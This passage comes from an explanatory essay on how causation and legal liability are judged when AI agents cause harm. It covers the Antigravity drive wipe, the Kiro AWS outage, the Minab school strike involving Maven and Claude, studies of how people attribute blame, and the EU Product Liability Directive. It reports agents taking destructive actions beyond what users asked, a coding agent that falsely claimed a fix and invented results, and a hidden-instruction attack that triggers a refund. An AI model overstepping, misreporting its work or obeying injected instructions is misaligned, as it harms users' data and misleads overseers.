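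Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to assume a mundane error when in doubt, but they call the boundary between failing to follow instructions and pursuing a different goal "inherently blurred". When a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a cache, the agent ran a delete command on the whole drive instead of one folder and destroyed years of photographs and client work. The result would look the same whether the agent had misread the request or ignored the user's wishes. The researchers acknowledge that limited ability may explain the most serious harms to software and data better than scheming does.

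They expect that explanation to become less plausible as models improve. That expectation is reasonable for simple misunderstandings, but a very capable agent can still act on a wrong file path or an outdated document. To rule that out, investigators need a record of what the agent was given, which a screenshot rarely contains.

Many of the posts include a confession. One coding agent reported a bug as fixed when it wasn't, invented results to match, and then said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". A confession made under accusation is weak evidence of the original motive, since the steering experiments showed that models can admit to misconduct that never happened. The invented results are better evidence because they don't depend on the agent's account of itself.

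### An outage with two explanations

The study's list of harms includes a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon rejected this explanation and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It added that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

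If the reported facts are right, the two explanations can both be true. Narrower permissions would presumably have blocked the deletion, and Kiro wouldn't have attempted it if it had chosen a less drastic repair. The broad permissions and Kiro's choice would then both be but-for causes, like the two wrong steps behind the refund.

Amazon's point about other tools shows that the access settings were dangerous, but not that this outage would have happened without Kiro's decision. To find out how unusual the decision was, Amazon could give Kiro the same task many times in a copy of the environment and compare its choices with those of human engineers. Amazon reported no such test in its statement. It did say that it now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which would help whether the outage is blamed on the access settings or on Kiro's decision.

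### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on 26 November. The public accounts therefore come mostly from unnamed officials and parties with an interest in the outcome.

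One explanation is outdated intelligence. The school's site had once been part of a military compound, and the target data still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

Another explanation is that officials ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. They said officials had disregarded the warnings for "expediency", although the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts.

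Officials involved in the investigation also said the military relied too much on AI. It used Maven, a Palantir system that combines many sources of data and helps commanders select targets. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) blamed humans, not AI.

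These explanations can all be true, since the wrong entry did harm only because nobody corrected it in time. But two of the accounts are hard to reconcile. If the software displayed alerts about old data, it is odd to criticise staff for expecting them. The sources may be describing different programs or different kinds of alert, and a log of what each person saw would settle the question.

Whether reliance on AI caused the strike also depends on the baseline. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Without it, somebody might have looked at the site more closely, or might have copied the same wrong entry by hand. Another baseline is a version of Maven that checks for inconsistencies. Palantir has since added such a function, but nobody has said publicly whether it would have caught this error. The officials were also unsure whether a review by the team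 responsible for preventing civilian harm would have caught it. The Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one at the command that carried out the strike.

Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance. To judge what the ranking contributed to the strike, investigators would need to know where it placed the school and whether commanders would have struck the site that day without it.

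The staff cuts and rushed planning don't fit easily into any of Ezell and colleagues' three classes, which concern the agent and its immediate situation. The aviation scheme they cite as a model has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences. Sidhu and colleagues come closer to that scheme by recommending that records of oversight, safeguards and approvals be preserved. In a case like Minab, those records may be more useful than the software's logs.

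### Whom people see as the cause

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it matters how ordinary people judge cases involving AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. In other versions, the user orders the hacking, or the human and the AI swap roles. Participants rated how much each party had caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

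| Story | Gave the instruction | Did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack accounts | Human 82 | AI 62 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts | AI 56 | Human 84 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | Human 51 | AI 80 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | AI 27 | Human 93 |

When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants saw the human as the greater cause in either role. When the order was harmless, they put more weight on whoever chose to hack. In another version, the AI decided for itself to seek money and power, but participants rated it about the same as when the user had asked for money.

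Participants didn't base these ratings only on the but-for test. In the first story, they thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the human and without the AI, but they rated the human 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little freedom to refuse.

Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. Participants judged the developer about as harshly for skipping safety tests as for ignoring their results. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The rating of the user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. The two ratings come from separate studies, so some of the drop may be due to differences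 in the samples or the wording. If the effect is real, a lawyer could make a user look less responsible just by describing the software in more detail.

In an earlier experiment, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late (*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*). The human had information about road closures, and the AI had information about traffic. At one point the human decided who would drive the rest of the way.

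Some pairs of commutes differed only in whether the opposite decision would have got the car there on time. When it would have, participants held the human about 6 points more responsible on a 100-point scale, but the uncertainty range just included zero. Their ratings of the AI depended mostly on how long it had driven. On average, participants held the human more responsible than the AI, perhaps because the human had the final say over who drove. So the two experiments together don't show a general tendency to blame people more than machines, or the reverse.

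### Causation in court

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and whether the connection between the two is close enough to justify liability. The second question often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. If an attacker's hidden instruction triggers a refund, the developer might argue that the attacker's deliberate act broke the connection. That argument is weak where such attacks are well known and the developer was supposed to guard against them.

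In English and American civil cases, the claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so a probability of necessity above 50 percent would be enough. The probability for the hidden instruction is well above that threshold. A claimant with only the data on the broken parcels would lose, because the claimant has to prove causation and those data are consistent with any probability of necessity.

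### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) shifts part of that cost to manufacturers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market or into service after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they weren't careless.

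Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so the shop can't use it to recover a refund. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. If an agent sold under the new rules wiped a user's drive, as Antigravity did, the user could claim for lost photographs but not for lost client work.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 9 makes the evidence easier to get. Once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. Article 10 then tells courts when to presume what the claimant can't prove:

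- **The defect**, if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- **The causal link**, if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Either or both**, if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

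According to the directive's preamble, a claimant relying on the last rule doesn't have to explain an AI system's particular characteristics, or how they make causation harder to prove, for a court to accept that the difficulties are excessive.

The user whose drive was wiped could argue that deleting everything in response to "clear the cache" is an obvious malfunction. If the court agrees, it presumes a defect, and lost files are the typical result of such a defect. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that the user had approved the command. A presumption therefore determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, without establishing what caused the damage.

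This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend, since a company without logs has little evidence to rebut a presumption. The outcome is less clear if a company deleted its logs on schedule before anyone complained. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so the missing logs may not be enough for a court to presume a defect. But their absence would support the claimant's argument that proof is excessively difficult.

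When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The victim therefore doesn't need to know each company's share, and the companies can argue about that among themselves after one has paid. An outsider's contribution, such as a hidden instruction that exploits a security flaw, doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim for a defective product.
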